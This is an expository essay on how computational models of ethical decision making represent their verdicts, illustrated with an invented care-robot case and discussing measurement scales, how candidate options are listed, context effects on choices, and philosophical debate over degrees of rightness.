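# Representing graded and multi-option outcomes in computational models of ethical decision making

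## What a machine's moral verdict can look like

A computational model of ethical decision making is a program that takes a description of a situation and works out which of the available actions are morally better or worse. The field of machine ethics builds such programs, which range from logic programs that check a robot's plan against rules to neural networks that learn from thousands of human judgments. They differ in their moral theory, their engineering and the form of their answers, though the last gets less attention. One program returns "forbidden", another returns a score of 7 out of 10, and another returns a ranked list of actions or a message that it cannot decide. A system's answer space is the set of all verdicts it can give, and the choice of answer space limits which moral distinctions the system can convey to the person relying on the answer.

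### What goes in and what comes out

Such a program needs a description of the situation, a list of options (the candidate actions it must choose between or judge) and some moral information, such as rules, estimates of consequences or examples of past judgments. *Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) describes a small system that shows these parts clearly. A planner supplies candidate actions, each with yes-or-no facts about whether it endangers life, involves a deliberate lie or discloses private information. The moral information is a table of properties with priorities: 100 for protecting life, 50 for truthfulness and 40 for privacy. To compare two actions, the program starts at the highest priority, counts how many properties each action violates there, and moves down a level only if the counts are equal. When an attacker asks where somebody is, telling the truth endangers a life,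 while lying violates only truthfulness. The program therefore ranks the lie higher, but can still report it as a violation of truthfulness.

The verdict depends on how the input describes each option. If the description wrongly classes a manipulative message as harmless, the comparison will run correctly and still give a bad answer, as Drechsler and Plump acknowledge.

Existing systems vary in both their inputs and their outputs. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) surveys 49 papers describing 48 ethical machines. About 36% of the machines took their cases as logical statements, 21% as numbers, 30% as language and 34% as real or simulated sensor data (a few used more than one). The survey separates judgment provision, where the machine evaluates an action, from action selection or execution, where it picks one. A judgment may be binary or fall on a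 scale, such as from "very unethical" to "very ethical". Most of the papers deal with selection, while about 15% deal with judgment and leave it to a human to act. The distinction affects the answer space because a selecting machine can simply name its chosen option, whereas a judging machine needs a verdict for any option it is given, including those nobody would choose.

Zhong, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Machine Ethics*, sort the field by the stages of a decision. "Source" is where the moral guidance comes from: rules, consequences, virtues, or datasets of human judgments. "Decision" is the technique, either top-down from a stated theory, bottom-up from examples, or a hybrid. "Evaluation" is the method of checking the result. Particular sources tend to go with particular techniques. Roughly 70% of the works that start from rules or consequences proceed top-down, and roughly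 80% of those that start from datasets proceed bottom-up. Nearly half of the top-down papers include no evaluation.

Neither survey has a separate heading for the form of the answer, so systems that give quite different kinds of answers are grouped together. Zhong and colleagues' utility-based group includes a home robot that scores each action from −5 to 5 under each of Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, then adds the scores to get a total for that action. The group also includes a method that gives a yes-or-no answer on whether a whole plan is morally permissible.

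### A patient refuses a dose

The differences are easier to see in an invented case, where a patient refuses a dose of medicine and a care robot has five options. Each option has an invented score from −2 (very bad) to +2 (very good) on each of three criteria, which are morally relevant ways in which options can differ.

| Option | Preventing harm | Benefit | Autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Accept the refusal and record it | −2 | −1 | +2 |
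| B. Remind in 30 minutes, then accept | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| C. Remind in 30 minutes, then report to the nurse | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| D. Call the nurse now | +2 | +1 | −2 |
| E. Accept the refusal and leave no record | −2 | −2 | +2 |

E does as well as A on preventing harm and on autonomy, but worse on benefit, because without a record the next nurse may never learn of the missed dose. A therefore dominates E, meaning that it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so we can reject E without deciding how much autonomy matters compared with harm.

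Dominance removes only one option, because none of the other four is dominated. From A to D, the score for preventing harm rises at every step (−2, −1, +1, +2) and the score for autonomy falls at every step (+2, +1, 0, −2), so in any pair of these options, each scores higher than the other on one of the two. E has the lowest benefit score in the table, so it doesn't dominate any of them either.

### From yes or no to a distribution

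The simplest answer space is binary, where each option gets one of two labels. For example, an early neural network discussed by Zhong and colleagues classified cases of killing and letting die as acceptable or unacceptable. Standard deontic logic, the formal logic of obligation, has only three labels, which are obligatory, permitted and forbidden. To give binary verdicts on the care robot's options, somebody has to choose a cut-off. If the rule forbids any option with a −2 anywhere, B and C are permitted, and A, D and E are forbidden.

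A nurse who reads that output cannot tell that A is better than E, the only comparison in the table that is clear from the scores alone. She also cannot tell that A and D fail for opposite reasons, A because it leaves the patient exposed to harm and D because it overrides the patient's wishes. B and C look identical, although only C ends with a report to her. A different cut-off would not fix this, because any rule that permits A and forbids E must give B, C and D each the same verdict as one of those two.

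Ordered categories add grades between the two labels. The robot might return C as good, B as acceptable, A and D as doubtful, and E as unacceptable. This gives a finer deontic status, meaning the standing of an action as obligatory, permitted, forbidden or something in between. In *MM-SCALE* (2026), a test for AI models that take in both images and text, a model sees an image with a described action and must rate the action's moral acceptability from 1 to 5. A category can also represent the absence of an answer. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tests how far the wording and layout of a request change a model's verdict. When the researchers did not force the model to choose, they allowed "No Verdict" as a fifth class. As a check, they also collapsed the classes into two, according to whether the verdict implicated the person telling the story. Researchers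 can collapse categories afterwards in this way, but they cannot recover them from a binary record.

A full ranking separates options that share a category. One possible ranking here is C, D, B, A, E. Zhong and colleagues describe a learning system that returns its chosen action along with a ranking of all possible actions, which its designers added to make the choice easier to explain. But the top option may still be terrible, and a ranking alone can't show this. Drechsler and Plump address the problem by separately marking actions as inadmissible. An action is inadmissible if it breaks a strict rule, such as non-discrimination, when some alternative breaks none. If every candidate breaks a strict rule, the program reports this.

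A partial order, unlike a full ranking, can leave some pairs of options unranked. If dominance is the only ground for ranking, the care robot ranks only one pair, A above E, and leaves the other nine open. The options in each open pair are incomparable, which means that neither ranks above the other and they are not equal either. If D and E were equal, for example, A would have to be better than D because it is better than E, and nothing in the table supports that. A system that reports incomparable options as a tie is therefore reporting an equality it has no basis for.

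Drechsler and Plump's program returns "underdetermined" for cases it cannot settle, and they argue that an arbitrary tie-breaker would give a false impression of ethical certainty. But the program returns this output whenever two actions have equal violation counts at every priority level. Two actions that violate different properties of the same priority would therefore get the same output as two morally identical actions, and a reader could not tell a real tie from a conflict between duties.

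A numerical score can express how far apart two options are. With scores out of 10, the robot might give C 7, D 6, B 5, A 3 and E 1, which shows that C and D are close while E is far behind. Such a number is a degree of acceptability, and its designer has to state what it measures, since a 7 could stand for moral quality, the share of people who approve or the program's confidence. One robot in the survey by Zhong and colleagues avoids this ambiguity by scoring the predicted danger to a human, from 0 for safe to 10 for fatal. Unlike the partial order, a single score per option cannot represent incomparability, because any two numbers are either equal or in order.

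A set of acceptable options leaves the final choice open. The robot might return B and C and let the nurse decide. Each option is still either in the set or out of it, as in a binary verdict, but the system can build the set by comparing options. A fixed cut-off may forbid everything, whereas a comparative rule always leaves at least one option. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) compares policies, which are plans for what to do in each state that may arise. A policy's "non-acceptability" is its probability of leading to an outcome that a moral theory would condemn in retrospect. If some policy scores zero, the system should select it. If none does, the situation counts as a moral dilemma, and the morally acceptable policies are those with the least non-acceptability. These policies are acceptable only relative to the others, so a user who takes "acceptable" to mean that nothing is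 wrong with the policy will be misled.

The last form is a probability distribution, which can express disagreement or uncertainty that all the other forms hide. It must specify what the probabilities range over, which in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) is answers. For each dilemma, the researchers asked a language model for as many judgments as they had from people, then measured the absolute difference between the shares of human and model judgments that found the action acceptable. If 60 of 100 people accepted the action and the model accepted it 95 times in 100, the gap would be 0.35. A binary comparison would record agreement because the majority accepted the action in both cases.

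Aijaz, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Moral Judgment*, use a distribution over moral theories. Their model takes a case and returns three shares that sum to 1, for consequentialism (which judges acts by their outcomes), deontology (by duties and rules) and virtue ethics (by character). They object to binary and single-number verdicts because the same verdict can rest on different reasons. Withholding information, for instance, might minimise harm, follow an institution's rules or protect somebody vulnerable. The objection is fair, but a care robot faces a different question. Shares of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1 would indicate which theories best account for a decision, and the nurse would still not know whether to go to the patient.

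### What the numbers allow

Several of these answer spaces use numerals, and the same numerals can carry very different amounts of information. The usual vocabulary comes from the psychologist S. S. Stevens. On an ordinal scale, only the order of the values has meaning, so 1, 2, 3 could be relabelled 1, 2, 50 without losing anything. On an interval scale, the sizes of differences also have meaning, so the only harmless relabellings have the form x′ = ax + b with a positive, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, allows medians and percentiles on ordinal scales and reserves means and standard deviations for interval scales. *Statistics and Theory of Measurement* (1996) restates the underlying principle, which is to use only statistics that do not depend on the choice among legitimate labellings.

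The zero point of an interval scale is arbitrary, so ratios between its values mean nothing. An object at 60 degrees Celsius, for example, is not twice as hot as one at 30. Opinion ratings may not even form an interval scale. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, when people rate their agreement with a statement from 1 to 7, there is no obvious reason to think the step from 5 to 6 equals the step from 6 to 7. Moral ratings seem to have the same problem, yet *MM-SCALE* uses the mean of the human ratings as its correct answer, which treats the four steps between its five ratings as equal. Drechsler and Plump, by contrast, warn that their priorities only give an order, so 100 does not count for twice as much as 50.

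The care robot's table shows how adding ordinal scores can go wrong. With equally weighted criteria, the row totals are 2 for C, 1 for D, 0 for B, −1 for A and −2 for E, so C ("remind, then report") wins. Replacing every +2 in the table with +5 keeps the five labels in the same order, so on an ordinal scale the information is the same. But D ("call the nurse now") then totals 4 while C still totals 2, so D wins, although no moral fact about the case has changed. On an interval scale this relabelling would be illegitimate, because it stretches one step and leaves the rest alone, so it would not undermine the sums. Anyone who wants to add these scores must therefore first give a reason to think that the step from +1 to +2 is as large as the step from 0 to +1.

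Researchers disagree about how strictly to apply the rule. Stevens conceded that averaging ordinal data often gives fruitful results, and he thought a ban would serve no good purpose. He held that the error depends on how unequal the steps are. Velleman and Wilkinson, in *Nominal, Ordinal, Interval, and Ratio Typologies Are Misleading*, object to using his categories as a guide in statistical software, arguing that this ignores both the early criticisms and decades of later work on data analysis. The cautious reading is better suited to a moral verdict, at least where a change of labels would change what happens to the patient. Dominance is safe under either reading because it uses only the order of scores within each criterion, so A stays above E under every relabelling that keeps that order.

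## Listing the candidate actions

The care robot chooses among five options because someone listed five. A program that compares options can do no better than the best one on its list, so a different list could change the robot's choice even if the patient and the medicine stayed the same. The list is therefore part of the moral model. Whoever writes it has to decide what counts as a separate action, how finely to divide the possibilities, and which kinds of action to include.

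### What counts as an option

In both A and E the robot accepts the refusal, and the patient would see no difference between them. A list that described actions only by what happens at the bedside would merge the two and lose the only pair in the table that dominance can rank. Listing "remind in 30 minutes" and "remind in 31 minutes" separately would split actions too finely, because both would get the same score on every criterion. A workable rule is to separate two actions only if they differ on some criterion, so the list depends on which criteria the designer includes. If the designer later adds privacy, a reminder spoken aloud in a shared ward and one shown on a screen become two options.

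Delay is harder to list because it varies continuously. Ten minutes may do no harm and six hours may do a lot, with no natural boundary in between, so the designer has to pick a few values. Widely spaced values may miss the best delay, while closely spaced ones fill the list with near-duplicates.

The robot's list includes delay, but none of its five options has the robot ask why the patient is refusing. If the tablet is hard to swallow, the best action may be to arrange a liquid version, which the robot can't choose from this list however it weighs harm against autonomy. The list also omits partial help, such as persuading the patient to take the most urgent of several tablets. One sign of a missing option is that people who can answer in their own words keep suggesting something that isn't on the list. Another is that every listed option does badly on some criterion, although that may just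 mean the case is a real dilemma.

Doing nothing belongs on the list because it is what happens whenever the robot fails to act, but the choice to do nothing can be hard to interpret. In the footbridge dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody pushes a heavy man off a bridge into its path. *Beyond Trolleyology* notes that in such dilemmas the option with the best outcome usually requires action, while the option that respects moral rules requires none. A person who chooses to do nothing may be following a rule against killing or may be reluctant to act. To separate these motives, the article describes a variant in which the man is already falling and his body would stop the trolley. Following the moral rule now means grabbing his arm, while doing nothing saves the five.

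Removing a harmless option can also change how people judge the rest. Berman and Kupor report in *Moral Choice When Harming Is Unavoidable* that when every option does some harm, people become much more willing to accept additional harm for the same benefit, or even a smaller one.

### Compromise and reframed options

Many moral tests offer only two opposed actions. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, studied the effect of adding options. Their MoralAltDataset contains 307 dilemmas, each with two original options and two added ones. Of these dilemmas, 156 are human conflicts adapted from film plots and 151 are situations an AI system might face.

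One added option is a compromise that keeps at least one core moral aim from each original option and states a concrete rule for trading them off. If the care robot's original options were "accept the refusal" and "call the nurse now", the compromise (C) would give the patient 30 minutes to reconsider and still inform the nurse.

The other is a reframed option, which changes the structure of the conflict. It may introduce a new moral principle, include somebody the original options ignored, or change the time span or institution involved. The robot might ask what is wrong with the tablet and pass the answer to a pharmacist, which changes the question from whether to override the patient to what to prescribe. Choi and colleagues required both kinds of option to be realistic and to ease the conflict, though not necessarily to end it.

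Graduate students and graduates wrote the added options for 164 dilemmas. GPT-5 wrote them for the other 143, and the researchers filtered its output. Human judges and 15 language models then chose from either the two original options or all four. In the four-option test, compromise was the most frequent choice among people and most models. The table gives the percentage of dilemmas in which an added option won the vote among the five human judges, or among a model's answers to five differently worded prompts.

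| Who chose | Who wrote the added options | Compromise | Reframed | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | 34.8 | 25.6 | 60.4 |
| People | GPT-5 | 37.8 | 24.5 | 62.2 |
| 15 models (average) | People | 25.9 | 15.0 | 41.0 |
| 15 models (average) | GPT-5 | 52.1 | 29.9 | 82.0 |

If all four options were equally attractive, each would win about 25% of the time. So people show a moderate preference for compromises and none for reframed options. The models' average doubles when GPT-5 is the author. All 15 models show a gap, from 14 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 to almost 52 for Qwen 3.5 122B, so GPT-5 recognising its own work does not fully explain the result.

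Choi and colleagues warn that this comparison is descriptive rather than causal. People and GPT-5 wrote options for different dilemmas, so the dilemmas themselves may explain part of the gap. Quality may also explain part of it, since human evaluators in a separate comparison on the same dilemmas preferred GPT-5's compromises in 58% of match-ups and the human-written ones in 29%. The models may also favor the same style of writing. Testing each dilemma with both sets of options would help separate these explanations. Until then, a designer who uses one language model to write the list and another to judge it should not assume the second is an independent check.

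The longer list also changed which values the winning options expressed. In the film-based dilemmas, the share of winning options expressing freedom fell by less than 1 percentage point for people but by 4 to 8 points for the seven models shown. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the values. A test with only the two original options would not have found this difference between people and models.

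Choi and colleagues also report that models agree with people more often when people choose an added option (65% to 69% of the time) than when people choose an original one (50%). This finding looks weaker given that the models chose added options in about 60% of all dilemmas. A model that chose added options at random at that rate would match people 60% of the time in the first case and 40% in the second, so the actual agreement is only 5 to 10 points better than chance in both.

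The human evidence for any single dilemma is thin. With five judges and four options, two votes can win, and one person changing their mind can reverse the result. The researchers flagged cases without a majority for further review. Only 31 people, all under 35, took part in the two-option and four-option tests. The tests used separate groups, so the study cannot show that any individual changed their choice. The dataset is entirely in English. The main prompt included an instruction to consider whether an option was feasible and helped to resolve the conflict, which favours the added options. Under a neutral prompt, all 12 models tested chose them less often, by 1 to 13 points.

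### Is the middle option any good?

People might pick a compromise because they have weighed both sides, or because it sits in the middle. *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* (Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that helps distinguish these reasons. The researchers asked 1,745 US adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. Bombing civilians would make the enemy surrender sooner and save soldiers on both sides. In one version, 6 million soldiers die if the country bombs nobody, and almost all of them are saved if it kills 4 million civilians. Between these two extremes, every four civilians killed save about six soldiers.

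The possible answers are continuous, and the researchers rounded them to the nearest million lives to get two to seven options. Each participant judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged them again after a change in whether the soldiers had volunteered or the civilians had supported the war. Six scenarios offered only the two extreme options.

Guzmán and colleagues found that 71% of participants chose an intermediate option at least once. These "compromisers" chose one 58% of the time when it was available, far too often to be explained by accidental clicks. The researchers also checked whether the choices were consistent with each other. Someone who picks plan X when plan Y is available reveals that X seems at least as right to them, so a later choice that implies Y is better contradicts the first. The test, known as the generalised axiom of revealed preference, counts such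 contradictions, including those that run through a chain of choices. Random answers produced a median of 61 contradictions, while the median compromiser produced none.

The researchers used this result against psychologist Joshua Greene's theory that a non-negotiable emotional alarm ("do not kill bystanders") competes with calculation. Greene replied that his theory does not rule out compromise judgments. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answered that Greene had missed the main finding, which was that the compromises were consistent. Simulated people who made consistent extreme choices plus some random compromises did much worse on the test.

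Consistency alone does not rule out a habit of picking the middle. Someone who always chose the exact midpoint of the line would pass the consistency test, because the midpoint also maximises civilians spared multiplied by soldiers saved. Compromisers chose an extreme 42% of the time when a middle option was available, which is better evidence against the habit. Participants as a group also saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them, and 78% of individuals changed some judgments when the facts about who was willing changed. Most people in this experiment seem to have been weighing the two sides.

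Offering a middle option can hide large differences between language models. Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, describes a pilot study of altruism with three options per scenario: favour yourself, favour the other person, or take a balanced course. Every model chose "Balanced" every time. Andric then removed the balanced option and tested 24 models on 17 two-option scenarios, and the models favoured others in 48% to 85% of their choices. The new scenarios also used concrete amounts and asked what a friend should do, so removing the middle option may not account for the whole spread. The two-option test also distorts the results. One of its questions is whether a friend with $100 should keep all of it or donate all of it, and a model that recommends donating everything might have recommended donating half if that had been an option.

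Choosing the middle option every time is a warning sign, but it doesn't prove a fault, since the balanced course may have been best in every scenario. A better test is to change which option is in the middle. A researcher could ask a model to choose between giving away nothing, $50 or $100, and then between nothing, $25 or $50. A model that picks $50 the first time and $25 the second is probably choosing by position, since $50 was available both times.

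A third option may also express a definite moral view. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, asked who should get a kidney when one of two patients had damaged their own health, and allowed the answer "decide randomly". Most people (67.6%) chose the patient without the harmful habit, while models that reason before answering did so only 9.4% of the time and mostly chose to randomise. The models' choice may reflect a view about fairness rather than evasion, since they also rated allocation by past behaviour as more unfair than people did (5.6 against 3.9 out of 7) and still preferred to randomise when the option was reworded as a coin flip. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), which used different kidney cases, models rarely chose a coin flip, and did so less often than people. So a designer can't assume that a random option is just a way of not answering, and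 whether to let the system abstain is a separate question.

### When a new option changes the old ranking

Near-duplicate options can change the result of a vote by splitting their support. Suppose ten nurses vote on the robot's options, and C (remind, then report) beats D (call now) by six votes to four. Suppose C is then split into two versions, with waits of 25 and 35 minutes. If the six nurses divide evenly, each version gets three votes and D wins, although no nurse has changed her mind about whether to wait. A group of similar options that together get more votes than the winner is a sign of this problem. The remedy is to merge them or collect full rankings instead of single votes.

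Probabilities can split in the same way. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, a commercial model that gives each option on a list a probability. The task was sorting short texts, such as questions from bank customers, not moral judgment. They added a paraphrase of the strongest wrong answer to the list. If each option had a fixed strength and took a proportional share, the right answer's average probability would have dropped from about 66% to 49%. It dropped only to 64%, so Jev treated the two wrong answers largely as one option. It gave the paraphrase about a third of the pair's combined probability instead of half, and on the banking questions the duplicate changed the top answer about 15% of the time.

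The study mainly tested independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that the relative standing of two options does not depend on what else is on the list. Jev violated this principle. Even an off-topic label that received at most 0.1% of the probability typically changed the odds between the two leading answers by a factor of about 1.2, more than the variation between identical runs. With 255 options, the factor was about 2.8.

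Human choices shift too, and *DeepHalo* (2026) defines three of the usual patterns. In the decoy effect, a clearly inferior option makes the option that dominates it more attractive, so E might make A look better than it would alone. In the similarity effect, an option loses appeal when a similar one joins the list. In the compromise effect, an option gains appeal when extremes appear on either side of it. In *Trolley problems in context*, Shallow, Iliev and Medin (2011) found a similarity effect in moral judgment when they put pushing a man, switching the trolley to another track and doing nothing into one dilemma. Their participants rated every option separately, so vote-splitting can't explain the effect.

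*When killing the heavy man seems right* (Wiegmann and Meyer, 2015) reports that adding options to a dilemma changed how participants chose between the original two. With only those two options, 56% preferred to push one man to his death to stop a train rather than let it kill nine workers. The researchers then added four more ways to stop the train, which killed between two and five people. Among participants who chose either pushing or doing nothing from this longer list, 75% chose pushing.

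That result could arise even if everyone was consistent. The share of all participants who chose pushing barely moved (it was 52% with six options), while the share who chose doing nothing fell from 44% to 17%. People who refuse to push but are willing to throw a switch may have chosen one of the new options. In a further experiment, 29% approved of pushing in the two-option case when it came first, but 74% did when it came after the six-option case. Fixed personal rankings can't produce that difference. The philosopher Peter Unger, who predicted the original effect, thought the longer list corrects a mistaken intuition about the shorter one. The data can't show whether he was right, only that the answer depends on something other than the facts of the case.

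Such a change is a fault unless the new option alters a morally relevant fact about the old ones. A duplicate or a dominated option such as E alters no such fact, so it should not reverse the order of two others, though a grade based on an option's rank can still change when E leaves the list. Sometimes the new option carries relevant information. If "offer the liquid version" appears on the robot's list, then a liquid version exists, and calling the nurse over a refused tablet becomes harder to justify. A label like "best available" should also change when a better option is added.

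Adding an option can also change the moral character of an existing one. *All or nothing but if not all next best or nothing* discusses a puzzle from the philosopher Joe Horton, in which you can do nothing, save one child by sacrificing your arms, or save two children by making the same sacrifice. Doing nothing seems permissible because the sacrifice is so great. Saving only one seems wrong because you could save the other with no further sacrifice. If saving both were not an option, saving one would be admirable. The article's answer is that saving one is wrong but conditionally permissible, meaning permissible given that you are not going to save both.

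This complicates the obvious repair of judging each option separately. When Rajput and colleagues asked the model one yes-or-no question per option, its dependence on the list almost disappeared, but its accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points. Decoys would not affect a moral system built this way, but the system would have to give "save one child" the same verdict whether or not the second child could be saved. A designer can avoid this by including the relevant alternative in the option's description, as in "save one child when saving both would require no greater sacrifice".

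## Deciding what a degree of acceptability measures

The care robot's score of 7 out of 10 for option C (remind in 30 minutes, then report to the nurse) becomes "acceptability 0.7" when written as a fraction. A nurse who sees that number could interpret it in at least six ways, and what she should do next depends on which one is correct.

| What 0.7 could measure | What it would mean for C | A sensible response |
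|---|---|---|
| Goodness of the outcome | C should leave the patient fairly well off | Compare C with the other options and take the best |
| Seriousness of the wrong | C wrongs the patient slightly | Prefer an option that wrongs nobody |
| Partial rightness | C is mostly right and partly wrong | Apply a rule for choosing among partly wrong acts |
| Vagueness of the word | Half an hour is a borderline case of an acceptable delay | Have the ward set a limit |
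| Credence, the probability the system gives to a claim | The robot is 70% sure that C is right | Get more information |
| Approval | 70 of 100 nurses accept C | Find out why 30 object |

The arithmetic also depends on what the number measures. If 0.7 is goodness on an interval scale, we can average over chances, so an even chance of 0.9 or 0.5 is worth 0.7. If it stands for a wrong of seriousness 0.3, the wrongs add up, so a robot that does C on ten nights has committed ten of them, although its average score is still 0.7. If it is a share of approval, polling more people makes the estimate more precise but doesn't reduce the wrong to the patient. The margin of error is about 9 percentage points with 100 randomly chosen nurses and about 1 with 10,000.

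Vagueness and credence are easy to confuse because both can be expressed as numbers from 0 to 1. In some logics, a sentence can be true to a degree, and Knutsson (2021), in *Many-valued logic and sequence arguments in value theory*, distinguishes these degrees from probabilities. Suppose "C is acceptable" is 0.7 true and its denial is 0.3 true. On one common rule, "p and q" is as true as the less true of its parts, so "C is acceptable and C is not acceptable" is 0.3 true. If 0.7 is instead the probability that C is acceptable, the contradiction has probability 0. Philosophers still disagree about what a degree of truth is. The proposals Knutsson lists include the degree to which a thing has a property and the ease with which somebody can accept the sentence.

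Ranking acts by the credence that they are right can also lead to a bad choice, because it ignores how serious each wrong would be. Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, recounts an example from the philosopher Frank Jackson. A doctor has three treatments. One of the first two will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The third is safe and cures him almost entirely. Judged by the facts, the third is certain to be wrong, because one of the others is better. A system that scored treatments by its credence that they are right would give 0.5, 0.5 and 0, and would reject the only sensible choice. If killing counts as a wrong of 100 and an incomplete cure as a wrong of 1, the expected wrongs are 50, 50 and 1, so a system that minimized expected wrong would choose the safe treatment.

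### Partly right and partly wrong

Most moral theories do not allow an act to be partly right. According to what Peterson calls the binary theory in *Ethics in the Gray Area*, every act that has a deontic status is either right or wrong, never partly both. The theory still allows for dilemmas in which every option is wrong, and for some wrong acts to be worse than others, as murder is worse than speeding.

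Peterson defends a rival view, the gradualist hypothesis, which combines two claims. The semantic claim is that our moral language includes, and should include, concepts such as "somewhat right" and "almost entirely right". The normative claim is that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. Someone could accept that these concepts make sense and still deny that any act fits them, just as we can know what "unicorn" means without believing in unicorns.

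An example involving Alice and Bob shows where the degrees might come from. One act gives Alice 99 units of wellbeing and Bob 1, another gives them 50 and 49, and a third gives them both nothing. The first produces the largest total, the third is perfectly equal, and the second is close to the best on both counts. Peterson suggests that the second might be right to degree 0.99 and the other two to degree 0.5. We get the same figures if we rescale total wellbeing and equality to run from 0 to 1 and average them. The first act scores 1 for total wellbeing and 0 for equality, the second about 0.99 on each, and the third 0 and 1.

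Some readers will object to calling an act half right when it leaves two people with nothing. The view also implies that all five of the care robot's options are partly wrong, because none is best on all three criteria. Even E, which A dominates, could count as partly right for respecting autonomy.

Peterson rejects the argument that rightness must come in degrees because goodness does. Suppose an act is right as long as no alternative is determinately better, and dominance is the only ground for ranking the robot's options. Then A, B, C and D are all right and E is wrong. The verdict is binary even though the scores are graded and several pairs are incomparable.

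The linguist Daniel Lassiter's work on "ought" also shows that a graded word can supply the meaning of a yes-or-no word. According to Peterson, Lassiter's 2017 book defines a binary "ought" in terms of "better" and does not discuss gradualism. If "the robot ought to do C" meant that C scores at least 0.2 higher than every alternative, it would be false on the scores given earlier, because D has 0.6, and the definition would not make C partly obligatory.

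### How people use "somewhat right"

Peterson's first argument for gradualism is that the meaning of words depends on how people use them. If most competent speakers sincerely treat "right" and "wrong" as matters of degree, that is good evidence that rightness and wrongness, as we use the words, come in degrees. Peterson tested whether speakers do this in three online surveys, two of engineering ethics students (715 and 578 people) and one of 182 US voters.

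On a scale from 1 to 7, average agreement that moral rightness comes in degrees was between 5.4 and 5.7, close to the result for colours (5.7 to 6.2) and far above that for mathematical truth (2.2 to 2.7). But the moral statement also included the claims that the boundary of rightness is not always sharp and that some acts are somewhat right and somewhat wrong. A respondent who thought "wrong" was merely vague could therefore agree with much of it.

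Judgments of particular acts are more informative. When a man lied about his qualifications to get a job, 91% of respondents called it simply wrong. When another man broke the speed limit to take his wife to hospital in severe pain, 69% chose "right to some degree, but also wrong to some degree", and 72% chose the same answer when an airline captain lied to passengers to prevent panic. In the largest survey, only 4% of people consistently avoided graded answers.

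However, the way people were asked to answer had a large effect. In one case, a woman pressures and misleads her elderly father into getting a Covid vaccine. Of the people who chose from a list of answers, 46.5% picked the mixed verdict, but only 16.1% of those who wrote their own answer expressed one. Peterson also tried a more complex set of answers, which mentioned reasons for and against the act before giving an overall verdict. With these answers, mixed verdicts fell from 49.5% to 12.6% for the speeding husband and from 55.8% to 19.5% for the captain, but rose from 10.5% to 27.6% for the job applicant.

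People who gave mixed answers may have meant that the act was right in one respect and wrong in another, while still judging the act as a whole either right or wrong. Peterson considers this explanation and finds it a poor fit, partly because few people answered "I don't know" to a general question about lying. The two large falls make it look more plausible, since people who can acknowledge the reasons on both sides have less need to give a mixed verdict. The rise for the job applicant remains unexplained. Human ratings collected for a machine are ambiguous in the same way, because a 3 out of 5 might mean a middling verdict or a conflict between reasons.

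### Does moral conflict call for degrees?

In the chapter *Conflicting Reasons*, Peterson (2023) accepts that the way people now use the words cannot settle the matter, since it may not be the best way to use them. Gradualists must also show that the graded concepts are better.

The main argument is that a binary verdict ignores part of a moral conflict. *Multi-dimensional consequentialism and degrees of rightness* (Andrić and Tanyi 2015) sets out an early version. Suppose you can give Alice 100 units of wellbeing and Bob 50, or give each of them 60. Calling the first option right gives no weight to equality, while calling the second right gives no weight to the larger total. Peterson calls this a "deontic leap" and compares it with football, where a 3–1 win counts the same as a 4–1 win. He argues that in ethics every moral consideration has to count in the final verdict.

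Andrić and Tanyi reply that a binary theorist can recognise every goal without changing the verdict. The theorist can say that the first option is right as far as wellbeing goes and wrong as far as equality goes, and then judge it overall. Both considerations already appear in the analysis, so they need not appear again in the overall verdict. *Rightness, Parsimony, and Consequentialism* (2016) also defends the binary view against the charge of deontic leaps.

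Peterson objects that such remarks are pointless if they make no difference to what the agent does. But they can make a difference. Suppose you can save a child either by using somebody as a means or without using anyone as a means. A binary theorist has a reason to prefer the second rescue, and can explain that reason without appealing to degrees of rightness.

Andrić and Tanyi's reply seems stronger for a machine's output, because a single degree hides moral conflict just as a one-word verdict does. In Peterson's example, the 99–1 split and the act that gives nobody anything both get 0.5, for opposite reasons. A nurse would learn more from "C: good for safety, neutral on autonomy" than from 0.7. Moral conflict is a good reason to report more than one word, but the output can give the scores on each criterion instead of a degree.

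### More and less serious wrongs

A theorist who treats wrongness as binary may still want a number to measure its seriousness. Hurka concedes that one wrong act cannot be more wrong than another, but holds that it can be more seriously wrong. Similarly, a person either is or isn't over six feet tall, but someone who is six feet ten is over by more than someone who is six feet one.

Hurka starts from W. D. Ross's theory, in which several duties of different strengths bear on an act and can outweigh one another. This theory allows two simple measures of how serious a wrong is. The absolute-strength view uses only the strength of the duty the act violates. The gap view subtracts from that the strength of any duty the act fulfils. Suppose one act violates a duty of strength 10 and fulfils one of strength 6, while another violates a duty of strength 6 and fulfils one of strength 1. The first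 act is more serious on the absolute-strength view (10 against 6), but the second is more serious on the gap view (5 against 4).

Hurka uses the gap view for duties to do good. Somebody who should save ten people from drowning, but saves six and leaves to watch television, has done less wrong than somebody who saves none. The gap view is less convincing for a duty such as not killing. Suppose killing an innocent person is permissible only if it saves at least twenty others, and a doctor kills one to save five. The absolute-strength view makes this as wrong as failing to save twenty people, while the gap view makes it as wrong as failing to save fifteen. Hurka prefers a mixture of the two views, which gives 17.5 if they have equal weight.

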